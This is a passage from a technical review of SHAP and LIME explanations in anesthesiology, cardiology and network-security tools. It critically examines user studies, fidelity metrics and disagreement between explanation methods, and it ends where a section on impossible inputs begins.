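Prescience, an early medical use of SHAP, warns anesthesiologists that a patient may soon develop hypoxemia (low blood oxygen). Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) describe the system in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*. They trained its boosted-tree model on records from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. The model uses 3,905 features at each moment of an operation, too many to list on a screen, so the display groups related features and shows only the largest effects.

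The explanation shows each factor's effect as a multiplier of the odds of hypoxemia (low blood oxygen), because contributions that add in log-odds multiply in odds. For one patient, a normal pulse multiplied the odds by 0.75, a low tidal volume (the air moved in each breath) by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and everything else by 1.2. Together they made the odds 2.4 times the typical level. An anesthesiologist can't change the patient's weight during the operation but can adjust the ventilator.

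To test the system, five anesthesiologists watched replays of recorded surgeries and estimated the risk of hypoxemia. Each had Prescience's help on about half of the cases. The results, as ROC-AUC, were:

| Who made the prediction | Any time in the surgery, predicted at the start | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiologists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anesthesiologists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
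| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The doctors received the risk score and the explanation together, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation mattered. They would have done better by copying the score. When they moved away from it, they were more likely to be wrong than right, which is disappointing if an explanation is supposed to help people recognize a model's mistakes. The widely quoted estimate that Prescience could raise the share of hypoxemic events doctors anticipate from 15% to 30% is extrapolated from these replays. According to the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018), the team still planned to refine the system and its interface before deploying it in operating rooms.

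Predictions with explanations are now common in anesthesiology research but rare in practice. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) rated clinical integration in ten areas, including low blood pressure, delirium and kidney injury. They rated it low or very low in nine areas and moderate in the tenth, ultrasound guidance for regional anesthesia, where the explanations are heatmaps over an image. They found no prospective trial that compared outcomes around surgery between models with and without explanations.

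Doctors use the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial system that warns of low blood pressure, every day. Its algorithm is secret, and its warnings come with no explanation. Randomized trials found that it reduced the time patients spent with low blood pressure. Wang and colleagues think the secrecy probably contributes to its uneven adoption, but they acknowledge that clinicians act on opaque outputs when there is enough evidence of benefit.

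They argue that a bare "78% risk of low blood pressure" doesn't suggest what to do, while an explanation that points to the planned dose of propofol, an anesthetic, at least gives the doctor something to reconsider. However, a SHAP value describes what the model relied on and doesn't predict what would happen if the doctor changed it. For example, low blood pressure before anesthesia may predict trouble because it is a sign of illness, so raising it with a drug might not remove the risk.

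### Clinicians' decisions with and without explanations

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) makes the comparison that the Prescience experiment lacked. The study tested three forms of a decision-support system's output with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with the chart and a clinical interpretation. Their average usability rating rose from 60 out of 100 for the result alone to 69 with the chart and 73 with the chart and interpretation. The study also measured how far clinicians moved toward the system's advice, but greater acceptance helps patients only if the advice is good.

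The evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. Digital Health Insights, an online publication, describes an experiment in which an AI prediction alone improved diagnostic accuracy by 25.8%, while explanations written by a language model were associated with an improvement of 17.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the explanations may not have reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that they helped. The result may not apply to LIME or SHAP charts, which differ from written explanations.

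Other studies ask clinicians for their opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had produced from SHAP values for normal and abnormal heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper calls this "strong validation" of its approach, but the caption to its results correctly says that the survey is not prospective clinical validation. The cardiologists rated statements about the reports and did not have to catch wrong predictions, where extra trust would be harmful.

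In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular professionals compared SHAP with counterfactuals and anchors. A counterfactual describes a change to the record that would lead to a different prediction, and an anchor is a short rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same. Most interviewees thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview, and eight wanted to combine several types of explanation. One suggested showing SHAP by default and letting users click to see counterfactuals when a case needs more detail.

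Critical-care clinicians have to judge many alarms for deteriorating patients. In *The role of explanations in AI-generated alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians in Australia how they respond when different explanation methods give different reasons for the same prediction. LIME and SHAP can disagree in this way even on a small decision tree. The paper distinguishes the initial trust clinicians place in a tool because it seems useful from the trust they develop after learning how useful it is. A survey taken after one demonstration can measure only the initial trust.

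Some researchers publish SHAP charts without testing them on users. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), which covers patients with an irregular heart rhythm, acknowledges this limitation and warns that untrained readers can misinterpret SHAP. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that, after an hour of training, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations from a scheduling system, and those who viewed them more tended to be more satisfied. The study did not check whether the nurses read the charts correctly. The nurses also had more time to study a roster than they would have during an emergency.

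### Looking for shortcuts in heart monitors

Developers use explanations to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease or attack. *SoK* (2022), an overview of explanations in security, gives the example of a developer who checks that a malware classifier relies on relevant features of the malware. The method works best when the shortcut is easy to recognize. If a model predicts a difficult airway from a photograph of a patient's face, and a heatmap highlights the wall behind the patient, the developer knows something is wrong.

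Explanations of electrocardiogram (ECG) classifiers are harder to check. Sathi and colleagues built a classifier that sorts ECG records into arrhythmia (abnormal rhythm), ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) and healthy, with 92% accuracy. SHAP and LIME highlighted features that cardiologists also use, such as the heights of the P and R waves and the QT interval, so the model may have learned medically relevant patterns. But the records for each class came from a different public database, so the model could also have learned differences between the databases.

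A model could score well on this data by learning to tell the databases apart, because they contain different groups of people and were recorded with different setups. The height of a wave depends on electrode placement as well as on the heart, so a large attribution for R-wave height would look medically sensible whether the model had learned to recognize the disease or the database. Sathi and colleagues also removed beats that the software flagged as premature, missing or ectopic (starting in the wrong part of the heart), although such beats are a main sign of many arrhythmias. A better test would use healthy people and patients recorded on the same equipment.

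An explanation that contradicts medical knowledge isn't easy to interpret either. Stenwig and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues review, compared models that predict deaths in intensive care. SHAP's feature rankings often differed between models and conflicted with established clinical knowledge, even though the models were accurate. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut, SHAP divided credit oddly among correlated features, or the doctors' expectations were wrong.

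Wearable devices add the problem of unreliable measurements. Ganeshan and Magesh (2026), in *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, review 69 studies and describe SHAP as the dominant explanation method for structured data. The best-performing model in their review, DEEP-CARDIO, combines signals from wearable sensors with health records and has a reported accuracy of 99.9%. However, they give this figure for the Framingham and Statlog datasets, which they describe as tables of clinical variables, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on data from a watch.

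Ganeshan and Magesh note that ECG signals are sensitive to noise and electrodes, and that blood pressure sensors need calibration. If a loose sensor reports low oxygen, SHAP may correctly attribute the alarm to low oxygen, because that is the value the model received. The nurse still has to check whether the patient's oxygen is really low.

### Sorting alerts in a security team

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of SHAP during an established security team's ordinary work. The team's 11 analysts decided which automated alerts needed further action. The researchers added TreeSHAP charts to a classifier of files, such as PDFs, with red bars for features that suggested malware and green bars for features that suggested a harmless file. They recorded how the analysts handled alerts before and after the charts were added, and whether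 the analysts opened the charts.

The analysts made little use of the charts, and their decisions did not become more accurate. This was partly because the charts were in a separate scanning tool, while the classifier's verdict and most of what the analysts needed were in the main incident system. The cases were also difficult, because other software had already dealt with the obvious malware. The features were low-level file properties whose meaning was not self-evident, and most of the people who sorted alerts did not maintain the model.

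In an earlier experiment by the same group, which also included participants from outside security, people often agreed with the model regardless of the explanation. The number of features shown made no significant difference. Even an accurate explanation of the model can't help people catch errors if they ignore it.

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners, from front-line analysts to managers. The practitioners liked seeing the important features because they could compare the model's reasoning with their own. To respond to an attack, they also wanted to know how it related to earlier events and what to do next, such as which addresses or ports to block. SHAP can show that a high packet count raised a score, but not which machine an analyst should disconnect.

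Participants also worried about wasted time and misleading explanations. One described an analyst who reads a wrong explanation, dismisses the alert as a false alarm and misses a real attack. Another said the alerts from every tool they had used needed investigation, so explanations would save time only if they shortened that work. Most participants saw a tool's effectiveness as a key barrier to adoption, and false alarms were a particular problem. Few named resistance to adversarial attacks as a key factor. One wanted to see how a model changes when it is retrained, to learn how attackers are changing.

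More recent work has moved toward explanations in words. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, names three persistent barriers: poor integration with existing tools, explanations that don't match the concepts analysts work with, and the time needed to compute explanations during a live investigation. It also describes Kaneko and colleagues' PAIEL, which gives a language model extra information about the network protocol and context. Analysts judged PAIEL's explanations more accurate and more useful for action than the baseline model's.

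*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared written reasons, displays of the model's confidence, counterfactuals and combinations of these in a controlled study with security practitioners. The style of explanation significantly affected the accuracy of their decisions, their mental effort and how well their trust matched the system's reliability. This is evidence that presentation matters, but the study did not test the bar charts that LIME and SHAP software usually produces.

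*ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an AI assistant that used SHAP charts, among other aids, to help people classify intrusion alerts. Participants worked alone, with one round of help, or with repeated help, and the study measured their accuracy and time. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole tool, not of the SHAP charts alone.

### Intrusion detectors with built-in explanations

Many papers add explanations to a detector and test the detector. In *L-XAIDS*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) use LIME to explain single decisions and ELI5, a software tool, to rank features across the dataset. Their system classifies traffic from UNSW-NB15, a public intrusion dataset, with 85% accuracy and displays the ten most important features. They expect this to help security staff understand false alarms, recognize lesser-known attacks and keep audit logs.

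These benefits are plausible, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure them. At 85% accuracy, about one explanation in seven accompanies a wrong decision. To test whether explanations help, researchers would have to show people a mix of right and wrong decisions and count how many errors they catch.

Wang, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI transparency in IoT intrusion detection using explainable AI techniques*, conclude that LIME and SHAP let users understand and trust a detector's results. The only measures they name in their abstract are accuracy, precision and recall (the share of attacks that the detector finds), which describe the detector's performance rather than users' understanding or trust. They apply LIME and SHAP to decision trees and logistic regression, which people can often read directly, and argue that the two methods add insight even there.

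They also imagine a message that would help a security team by reporting that the packets are twice their normal size, come from a particular address on a particular device, and match the signature of a denial-of-service attack. LIME or SHAP could show that packet size mattered, but other software would have to identify the device and match the signature.

Alzubi and Stahl (2026), in *UNAD+*, pay more attention to the explanations themselves. Their system is meant to detect kinds of attack it has not seen before. A group of 100 anomaly detectors, trained only on benign traffic, votes on whether a flow is unusual, and a random forest then refines the decision. On CICIDS2017, a public dataset of benign and attack traffic, the forest reduced the false positive rate from 11.34% to 0.18%. LIME explains the forest's decision but not the detectors' vote.

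Alzubi and Stahl discuss the plausibility, stability and fidelity of the explanations. They report a fidelity of over 99%, but this figure measures how often a simple decision tree gives the same answer as the forest across a dataset, so it does not show how closely LIME matches the forest around any single flow.

As evidence that the explanations are plausible, Alzubi and Stahl note that LIME repeatedly highlighted meaningful features of the traffic. One was the initial TCP window in the reply, the amount of data that the replying machine will accept at the start of a connection. This value can reflect an attack, but it also depends on the machine's operating system and settings. In a small test network, a model could use it to recognize the machine that the researchers chose to attack. Alzubi and Stahl removed addresses and ports from the data to avoid such dataset-specific clues, but the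 window size may still have provided some.

LIME also gave readable explanations for attacks that the forest missed. Alzubi and Stahl count this as an advantage because a developer can see which features pushed the prediction the wrong way. An analyst who doesn't know that the prediction is wrong doesn't get this benefit, and may find the explanation as convincing as any other.

They judged stability by inspecting representative cases and found the explanations "broadly consistent" when they looked again or changed the input slightly, but they report no number for this. Running LIME with several seeds on a random sample of flows and reporting the top-k overlap would have shown how often the explanations changed, including on flows they didn't inspect.

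It is hard to say how common this informal approach is. The anesthesiology review by Wang and colleagues found no standardized framework for evaluating explanations, so each research team in that field decides what counts as a test. Some security researchers use more formal checks. For example, *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) compares explanations with features that analysts chose. A reader therefore needs to check how a paper tested its explanations before relying on a word such as "stable".

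### Choosing features and keeping records

Feature selection is easier to test than decision support, because researchers can check whether a smaller model stays accurate on new data. The anesthesiology review describes a model by Li and colleagues that predicts lung complications in surgical patients aged 65 and older. The full model had a ROC-AUC of 0.881 on patients the researchers followed prospectively. Among the factors that doctors can change, those SHAP ranked highest included driving pressure, a measure of the pressure the ventilator uses to inflate the lungs. A simplified model with 20 variables scored 0.864, and doctors can use it through a web page.

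Developers can use SHAP to choose features, but simpler methods exist. Alzubi and Stahl ranked features by information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label, then added them one at a time and kept the set that performed best. SHAP rankings can mislead when two features carry nearly the same information, as systolic and mean blood pressure do. If SHAP splits the credit between them, both may look unimportant, and a developer who drops both loses information the model needs.

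Explanations can also become part of an official record. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that gives sessions on Amazon's cloud service a risk score and can restrict them automatically. Its audit record includes the SHAP value of every feature behind a decision. In one example, the system restricted a session with a risk score of 87.3. The session's length, which was in the normal range, was the only feature that lowered the score, and it did so only slightly.

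A user who complains about the restriction can at least learn what the system relied on. To recompute the numbers, a reviewer also needs the model version and the SHAP settings.

The paper also reports that LIME and SHAP agreed on the top three features in 91.4% of 500 high-risk decisions by an isolation forest, a model that flags records that random splits easily separate from the rest. Yet it states that SHAP's TreeExplainer can't explain isolation forests, although current versions of SHAP support them. If the SHAP values came from a different model, the agreement suggests that the two models use similar features, but it would not show that either explanation is correct.

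### Networks of medical devices

Bedside monitors and wearable sensors send their readings over a network, so one classifier can take both the patient's vital signs and the traffic that carries them as input. In WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a public dataset from Washington University in St. Louis, each record combines flow features with readings such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, and a label marks the traffic as normal or as part of an attack.

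Suppose such a classifier labels a record as an attack, with an attribution of +0.40 for an oxygen saturation of 82% and +0.05 for all the flow features combined. The model may have learned that attackers in the training data insert alarming readings. A patient who is really short of oxygen could produce the same record and explanation. If the flow features had most of the attribution instead, a network problem would be more likely, but the patient could still be ill. In both cases a nurse should check the patient first, ideally with a second sensor that doesn't use the same connection.

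It is also unclear who should read these explanations. A nurse may not know what an unusual packet count means, and a security analyst may not know whether a heart rate of 130 is normal for a patient with a fever. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* covers both arrhythmias and intrusions on connected medical devices, but the 12 cardiologists in its study rated only explanations of heartbeats. Testing a combined alarm would require nurses and analysts to work on the same cases, including some in which the patient is ill while the network is under attack.

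## Fidelity: does the explanation match the model?

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier computes. Nurses and analysts can find an explanation convincing even if it describes the model wrongly. Fidelity also matters for detecting attacks, because if the explanations never matched the model, a change in them is weak evidence that the model has changed. Researchers measure fidelity in several ways, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

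### Comparing predictions

LIME's surrogate makes its own prediction for a record, and SHAP's baseline and attributions add up to one. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, use two measures that compare this reconstruction with the model's output:

$$\text{score fidelity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-|p_i-q_i|\big),\qquad \text{decision fidelity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i=\hat y'_i\big]$$

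Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for record $i$, and $q_i$ is the reconstructed probability. The labels $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y'_i$ follow from these probabilities, and the bracket equals 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. For the patient with two warning signs in the earlier example, the alarm's score was 0.90 and the equally weighted surrogate predicted 0.80. The score fidelity is therefore 0.90, and with an alarm threshold of 0.5, the decision fidelity is 1.

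Neither measure checks how the explanation divides the prediction among the features. SHAP gave the same patient 0.30 for heart rate and 0.50 for oxygen, on top of a baseline of 0.10. If a programming error swapped the two attributions, the total would still be 0.90, and both measures would give perfect scores. Sarpong and Commey call this kind of check trivial for methods that guarantee additivity.

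Decision fidelity can also be misleadingly high when one label is rare. If a detector labels 99.9% of flows benign, a surrogate that always outputs "benign" has a decision fidelity of 0.999 but doesn't show which features affect the detector's decisions.

### Removing features

Removal tests check the attributions themselves. The simplest replaces the $k$ highest-ranked features with neutral values, such as their averages, and measures how far the model's output falls:

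$$\Delta_k(x)=f(x)-f\big(x \text{ with its top } k \text{ features replaced}\big)$$

If the explanation is right, the fall should be large. A companion test keeps only the top features and checks how much of the prediction survives. A third version, faithfulness correlation, replaces many random sets of features $S$ with baseline values $b$ and correlates the attributions with the falls:

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\; f(x)-f(x_{S\to b})\Big)$$

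Removal tests can fail when either of two features is enough to produce the same output. If a high heart rate and low oxygen can each trigger an alarm, replacing one in a record that has both changes nothing, although the model uses both. The replacement can also create an impossible record, and the output may fall for that reason. Requiring realistic records can change the results. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, found that LIME's faithfulness correlation changed sign in five of 12 comparisons when its altered records had to obey protocol rules.

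ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids testing a model on records unlike its training data by training a new model without the top-ranked features. If the new model loses much more accuracy than one trained without randomly chosen features, the ranking was informative. But ROAR needs a new model for every test, and it evaluates rankings across a dataset, so it can't confirm the explanation of a single alarm. The new model may also learn to use a correlated feature that the old one ignored.

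Another measure, infidelity, subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the record and compares the change that the attributions predict with the actual change:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathrm{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity means the explanation matches the model more closely. Yeh and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey review, showed that for any fixed choice of perturbations, the attributions with the lowest infidelity are a least-squares fit to the model's responses. LIME also fits a linear model to responses, so a method's infidelity score may be better partly because the method perturbs records in the same way as the test. This may help explain why, in the same review, a method often ranks first on one fidelity measure and last on another.

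A more basic check replaces the model's weights with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on the model and would be useless for finding an altered model. Passing this check is necessary but doesn't prove that the explanation is correct. Sarpong and Commey's overview lists published results for many gradient-based methods but none for LIME, KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP.

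### Faithful, correct and plausible

An explanation can match the model, the truth or an expert's opinion, and these often differ. Suppose an intrusion detector has learned to recognize the machine that researchers attacked in their test network. A faithful explanation attributes most of the prediction to the features that identify that machine. An analyst would probably reject this explanation in favor of one that pointed to the packet rate, even though that one is wrong about the model.

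Researchers call an explanation plausible when it agrees with human judgment. Plausibility is worth measuring because people have to use the explanations. But if a study scores explanations by their overlap with an expert's list of important features, a method can score well by hiding the model's mistakes.

### Random forests on four healthcare tables

Qureshi and colleagues applied LIME and TreeSHAP to random forests of 100 trees, trained on four public datasets. One dataset has 26,284 survey records and is used to predict Caesarean sections. The others are smaller and concern diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes), breast cancer and early signs of diabetes. They chose random forests because these had the best average rank among five kinds of model. They used the same kind throughout so that differences between explanations would not come from differences in the kind of model.

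| Dataset | Forest's accuracy | LIME, score fidelity | LIME, decision fidelity | TreeSHAP, score fidelity | TreeSHAP, decision fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 0.985 | 0.890 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.679 | 0.832 | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Breast cancer | 0.971 | 0.883 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Early diabetes | 0.994 | 0.791 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

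TreeSHAP's score fidelity is 1.000 everywhere because its attributions always add up to the forest's output. Qureshi and colleagues say that this property is expected and is not empirical evidence that TreeSHAP outperforms LIME. The 0.994 for retinopathy reflects mismatches on two of 346 test records, and they attribute such small gaps to ties and rounding at the threshold.

LIME's results are more informative. On the retinopathy data, its probabilities were off by 0.168 on average, but its labels matched the forest's only 53.8% of the time, little better than a coin flip. On the early-diabetes data, its probabilities were further off, yet 91.7% of its labels matched. Two invented cases show how this can happen with a threshold of 0.5:

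| Forest's probability | Surrogate's probability | Score fidelity | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.90 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 | Yes |

A small error in the surrogate's score can change the label when the forest's probability is near 0.5, but even a large error may not matter when that probability is close to 0 or 1. The forest classified only 68% of the retinopathy records correctly, so many of its probabilities were probably near 0.5. If so, even a score fidelity of 0.832 isn't impressive. If all the forest's outputs lay between 0.33 and 0.67, a surrogate that always output 0.5 would have a score fidelity of at least 0.83.

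The retinopathy forest was also hard to summarize with rules. When Qureshi and colleagues required anchor rules to hold at least 90% of the time, the average retinopathy rule needed 11 conditions and applied to 2% of records, while the average early-diabetes rule needed about two conditions and applied to 36%.

LIME's explanations were limited to ten features, which may account for some of its errors. At the most detailed setting, SHAP's explanations included 15 to 25 features on average. A shorter explanation is easier to read, but the surrogate has fewer features with which to approximate the model.

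Qureshi and colleagues also added slight random noise to each record and summed the resulting changes in the attributions. The total averaged between 0.04 and 0.07 for LIME and at most about 0.013 for SHAP. The noise also altered coded categories, so a patient's sex could become 1.01. The researchers therefore do not treat the result as evidence of how explanations respond to realistic changes in a patient.

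The retinopathy result also shows that an explanation can be faithful to a model that is often wrong. TreeSHAP reconstructed the forest's probabilities exactly, although the forest was wrong about roughly a third of the test records. Simple explanations can also come from an inaccurate model. TabNet, one of the study's two models designed to be readable, often produced short explanations, but its accuracy on the early-diabetes data was only 40%.

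All four datasets contain static records, and no clinicians reviewed the explanations. A bedside monitor produces a stream of readings, each dependent on the ones before it, and sensors drop out. The gap between probabilities and labels could matter more at the bedside, because an alarm usually goes off just as the score crosses its threshold. A nurse may therefore consult the explanation when the surrogate is most likely to give the wrong label.

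### Alerts at a university security center

*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* uses real alerts collected over 60 days in 2022 at Tallinn University of Technology. The researchers trained an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, to classify groups of alerts as important or irrelevant. It correctly classified 99.6% of a balanced test set of 4,000. The researchers then explained 2,000 of its predictions with LIME, SHAP's DeepExplainer, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

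As a reference, the researchers used five features that the university's security team had named as determining whether an alert is important. Among them are how often the alert's signature fires per day and how similar the alert group is to others. The table gives means and, where the study reports them, standard deviations:

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
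| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.4209 ± 0.1835 | 0.3959 ± 0.2928 | 0.1761 ± 0.3815 | 0.7559 ± 0.2681 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 59.55% | 64.45% | 73.70% | 78.35% |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.3617 ± 0.1152 | 0.0245 ± 0.0862 | 0.1774 ± 0.2505 | 0.0008 ± 0.0004 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 3.0318 ± 0.0703 | 2.4677 ± 0.2074 | 2.1745 ± 0.4134 | 2.2635 ± 0.3299 |
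| Analysts' features found in the top ranks (higher is better) | 0.5250 ± 0.1041 | 0.4743 ± 0.1418 | 0.3410 ± 0.1545 | 0.6754 ± 0.0897 |
| Analysts' features' share of total attribution (higher is better) | 0.6234 ± 9.7008 | 0.6527 ± 3.8334 | 0.5939 ± 0.6840 | 0.7812 ± 25.2805 |

Monotonicity tests whether the model's probability responds as expected when features are added in order of importance. Maximum sensitivity, the study's measure of robustness, is the largest change in the explanation among nearby records with the same prediction. Complexity is the entropy of the attributions, which is low when a few features get most of the credit. LIME's complexity of 3.03 corresponds to credit spread evenly over about 21 features, and DeepLIFT's 2.26 corresponds to about ten.

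DeepLIFT did best on every measure except complexity, and the researchers recommend it. Its lead in faithfulness is large, but part of that lead may come from how faithfulness was measured. Faithfulness correlation replaces features with baseline values, which favors DeepLIFT if its single reference record contains similar values.

The two measures of faithfulness also rank the other methods differently. LIME comes second on correlation and Integrated Gradients last, but they swap places on monotonicity. If a study reported only one measure, its choice between LIME and Integrated Gradients would depend on which measure it reported.

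The last row is nearly meaningless because its standard deviations are so large. The study divides the attributions of the analysts' features by the sum of all attributions, in which positive and negative values can cancel. If the analysts' features get +0.40 and the others get −0.39, the "share" is 0.40 divided by 0.01, or 40. Using absolute values would have kept the share between 0 and 1.

The row above it, which is easier to interpret, shows that on average DeepLIFT's top five included between three and four of the analysts' five features, and SHAP's included between two and three. The researchers treat the analysts' list as the ground truth, but it describes what matters to analysts, and the LSTM could reach 99.6% accuracy using other features. The list is also the same for every alert, while a local explanation should vary between alerts. DeepLIFT's overlap therefore shows that its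 explanations are plausible to analysts, but its faithfulness correlation is better evidence that they match the model.

### Different reasons for the same alarm

If several methods gave the same explanation, it would matter less which one a security team chose. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs instead. Top-k overlap expresses the first of these comparisons:

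$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap}=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

$A_k$ and $B_k$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked features in the two explanations. Two random rankings of $n$ features have an expected overlap of $k/n$. An overlap of 50% in the top five is therefore no better than chance if the model has ten features, but well above chance if it has 80.

*Agree to disagree* (Dietz, Hajizadeh and colleagues, 2024) accounted for chance when comparing six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on intrusion detectors. The study used five kinds of model and three public datasets, with ten features kept from each, and explained 1,000 test records with every valid combination of model and method. By chance, two explanations would share an average of 2.5 of their top five features, but the number of features matching in order from first place would average only 0.113.

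Most pairs of methods agreed on the top five features, ignoring order, at least as much as chance would predict, but many disagreed even on the most important feature. On one dataset, methods that alter the input tended to agree with each other, as did methods that use gradients, but the two groups often disagreed about whether a feature raised or lowered the score. Nearly all the models were highly accurate, so poor models can't explain the disagreement. Some of it was harmless, since one method might choose the average packet size and another the maximum, and both features carry much the same information.

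Many of these comparisons also involve different models, which may use the features differently to reach the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models that make identical predictions can have substantially different attributions, especially if one is tree-based and the other linear. To test the explanation methods alone, researchers have to hold the model fixed.

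El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation of −0.137 between LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings on the same neural network, so the rankings were almost unrelated. In Qureshi and colleagues' healthcare study, the average rank correlation between the two methods' top features ranged from 0.08 for retinopathy to 0.66 for early diabetes. LIME's probabilities were least accurate on the early-diabetes data, where the two methods agreed most, so LIME can rank features much as SHAP does even when its surrogate's predictions are poor.

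*Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) compares SHAP with TRUSTEE, which trains a decision tree to imitate a detector across a whole dataset. The researchers picked a path through the tree, ran KernelSHAP on records that followed it, and counted how many of the path's features were also among SHAP's top features. They averaged this share over several paths for three neural-network detectors:

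| Detector | Agreement between TRUSTEE and SHAP | Fidelity of the full TRUSTEE tree (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| HorusEye | 0.381 | −1.365 |
| Kitsune | 0.167 | 0.786 |
| ENIDrift | 0.0 | 0.715 |

SHAP and the tree agreed most on HorusEye, the detector that the tree imitated worst. The tree's R² there was negative, which means that its predictions were further from HorusEye's outputs than a constant guess at their average would have been. Agreement with such a tree is no evidence that SHAP was right. For ENIDrift, SHAP's top features overlapped by only 0.133 between its own runs, so it was unlikely to agree with another method.

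The Kitsune tree was fairly faithful, but it had 133,377 nodes, too many to read. Pruning it to 37 nodes lowered its fidelity only to 0.721, so the conflict with SHAP is harder to dismiss as the result of a bad tree. However, the two methods have different aims. TRUSTEE looks for rules that separate benign from malicious traffic across the whole dataset, while SHAP divides each prediction among the input features.

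### What disagreement proves

Two methods can name different top features and both be correct if they measure different things. For example, we know exactly how the earlier linear alarm works: it adds 0.01 to its score for each extra heartbeat per minute. Suppose it also adds 0.02 for each extra breath per minute. The patient has a heart rate of 112 and a respiratory rate of 26, and the ward averages are 80 and 18. A method that reports slopes correctly ranks respiratory rate first, 0.02 to 0.01. SHAP correctly ranks heart rate first, 0.32 to 0.16, because the patient's heart rate is much further from the average.

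Sarpong and Commey defend the methods by arguing that if two methods treat absent features differently or use different reference records, they compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their results to agree. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly excludes differences between local and global explanations from its definition of disagreement, because the two describe different aspects of a model. By that definition, much of the conflict between SHAP and TRUSTEE would not count as disagreement.

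El-Mahmoud and colleagues' results provide some evidence for this view. When DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients explained the same network and used the same rule to choose reference records, their rankings correlated above 0.91 on three datasets. The two methods are closely related, however, so this doesn't show that LIME and SHAP would agree as closely if their settings matched.

The defense doesn't cover LIME's result on the retinopathy data, where the surrogate failed to approximate the forest, or cases where the same method gives different answers in two runs with the same settings. It also doesn't help a nurse who sees two conflicting lists of reasons and has to decide what to do. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of data scientists' responses to such conflicts either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or showed no idea how to resolve them.

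Sarpong and Commey suggest a better procedure. The user first checks that both methods explain the same output, in the same units and with the same features, then compares their reference records and how they treat absent features. Next, the user reruns each method with more samples to estimate its random error. Only a difference that remains after these steps counts as a real disagreement, and even that doesn't show which method is right.

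To test whether an explanation matches the model, researchers need to know which features the model uses. Bastings and colleagues developed one approach for text classifiers. They plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether each explanation method ranks it near the top. The same test could work for an intrusion detector. Researchers could give some of the training flows an unusual packet size and label them all benign, then check whether LIME and SHAP identify packet size when the model classifies such a flow as benign. An attacker would install a backdoor in much the same way, so the test would also measure whether the explanations can reveal one.

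## Explanations computed from impossible inputs

Some of the altered records that LIME and SHAP send to the model describe flows or patients that cannot exist. Suppose SHAP explains the remote login from the first section, a TCP connection, against a background record of a UDP connection. If SHAP keeps the login's TCP flags but takes the protocol from the background record, it creates a UDP flow with TCP flags, which UDP does not have. SHAP can also combine one patient's systolic pressure of 95 with another patient's diastolic pressure of 110, although diastolic pressure cannot exceed systolic. LIME can produce a flow whose average packet is longer than its longest packet. The training data contained no such records, so the model's output on them may be arbitrary, but it still affects the attributions.

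### How common impossible records are

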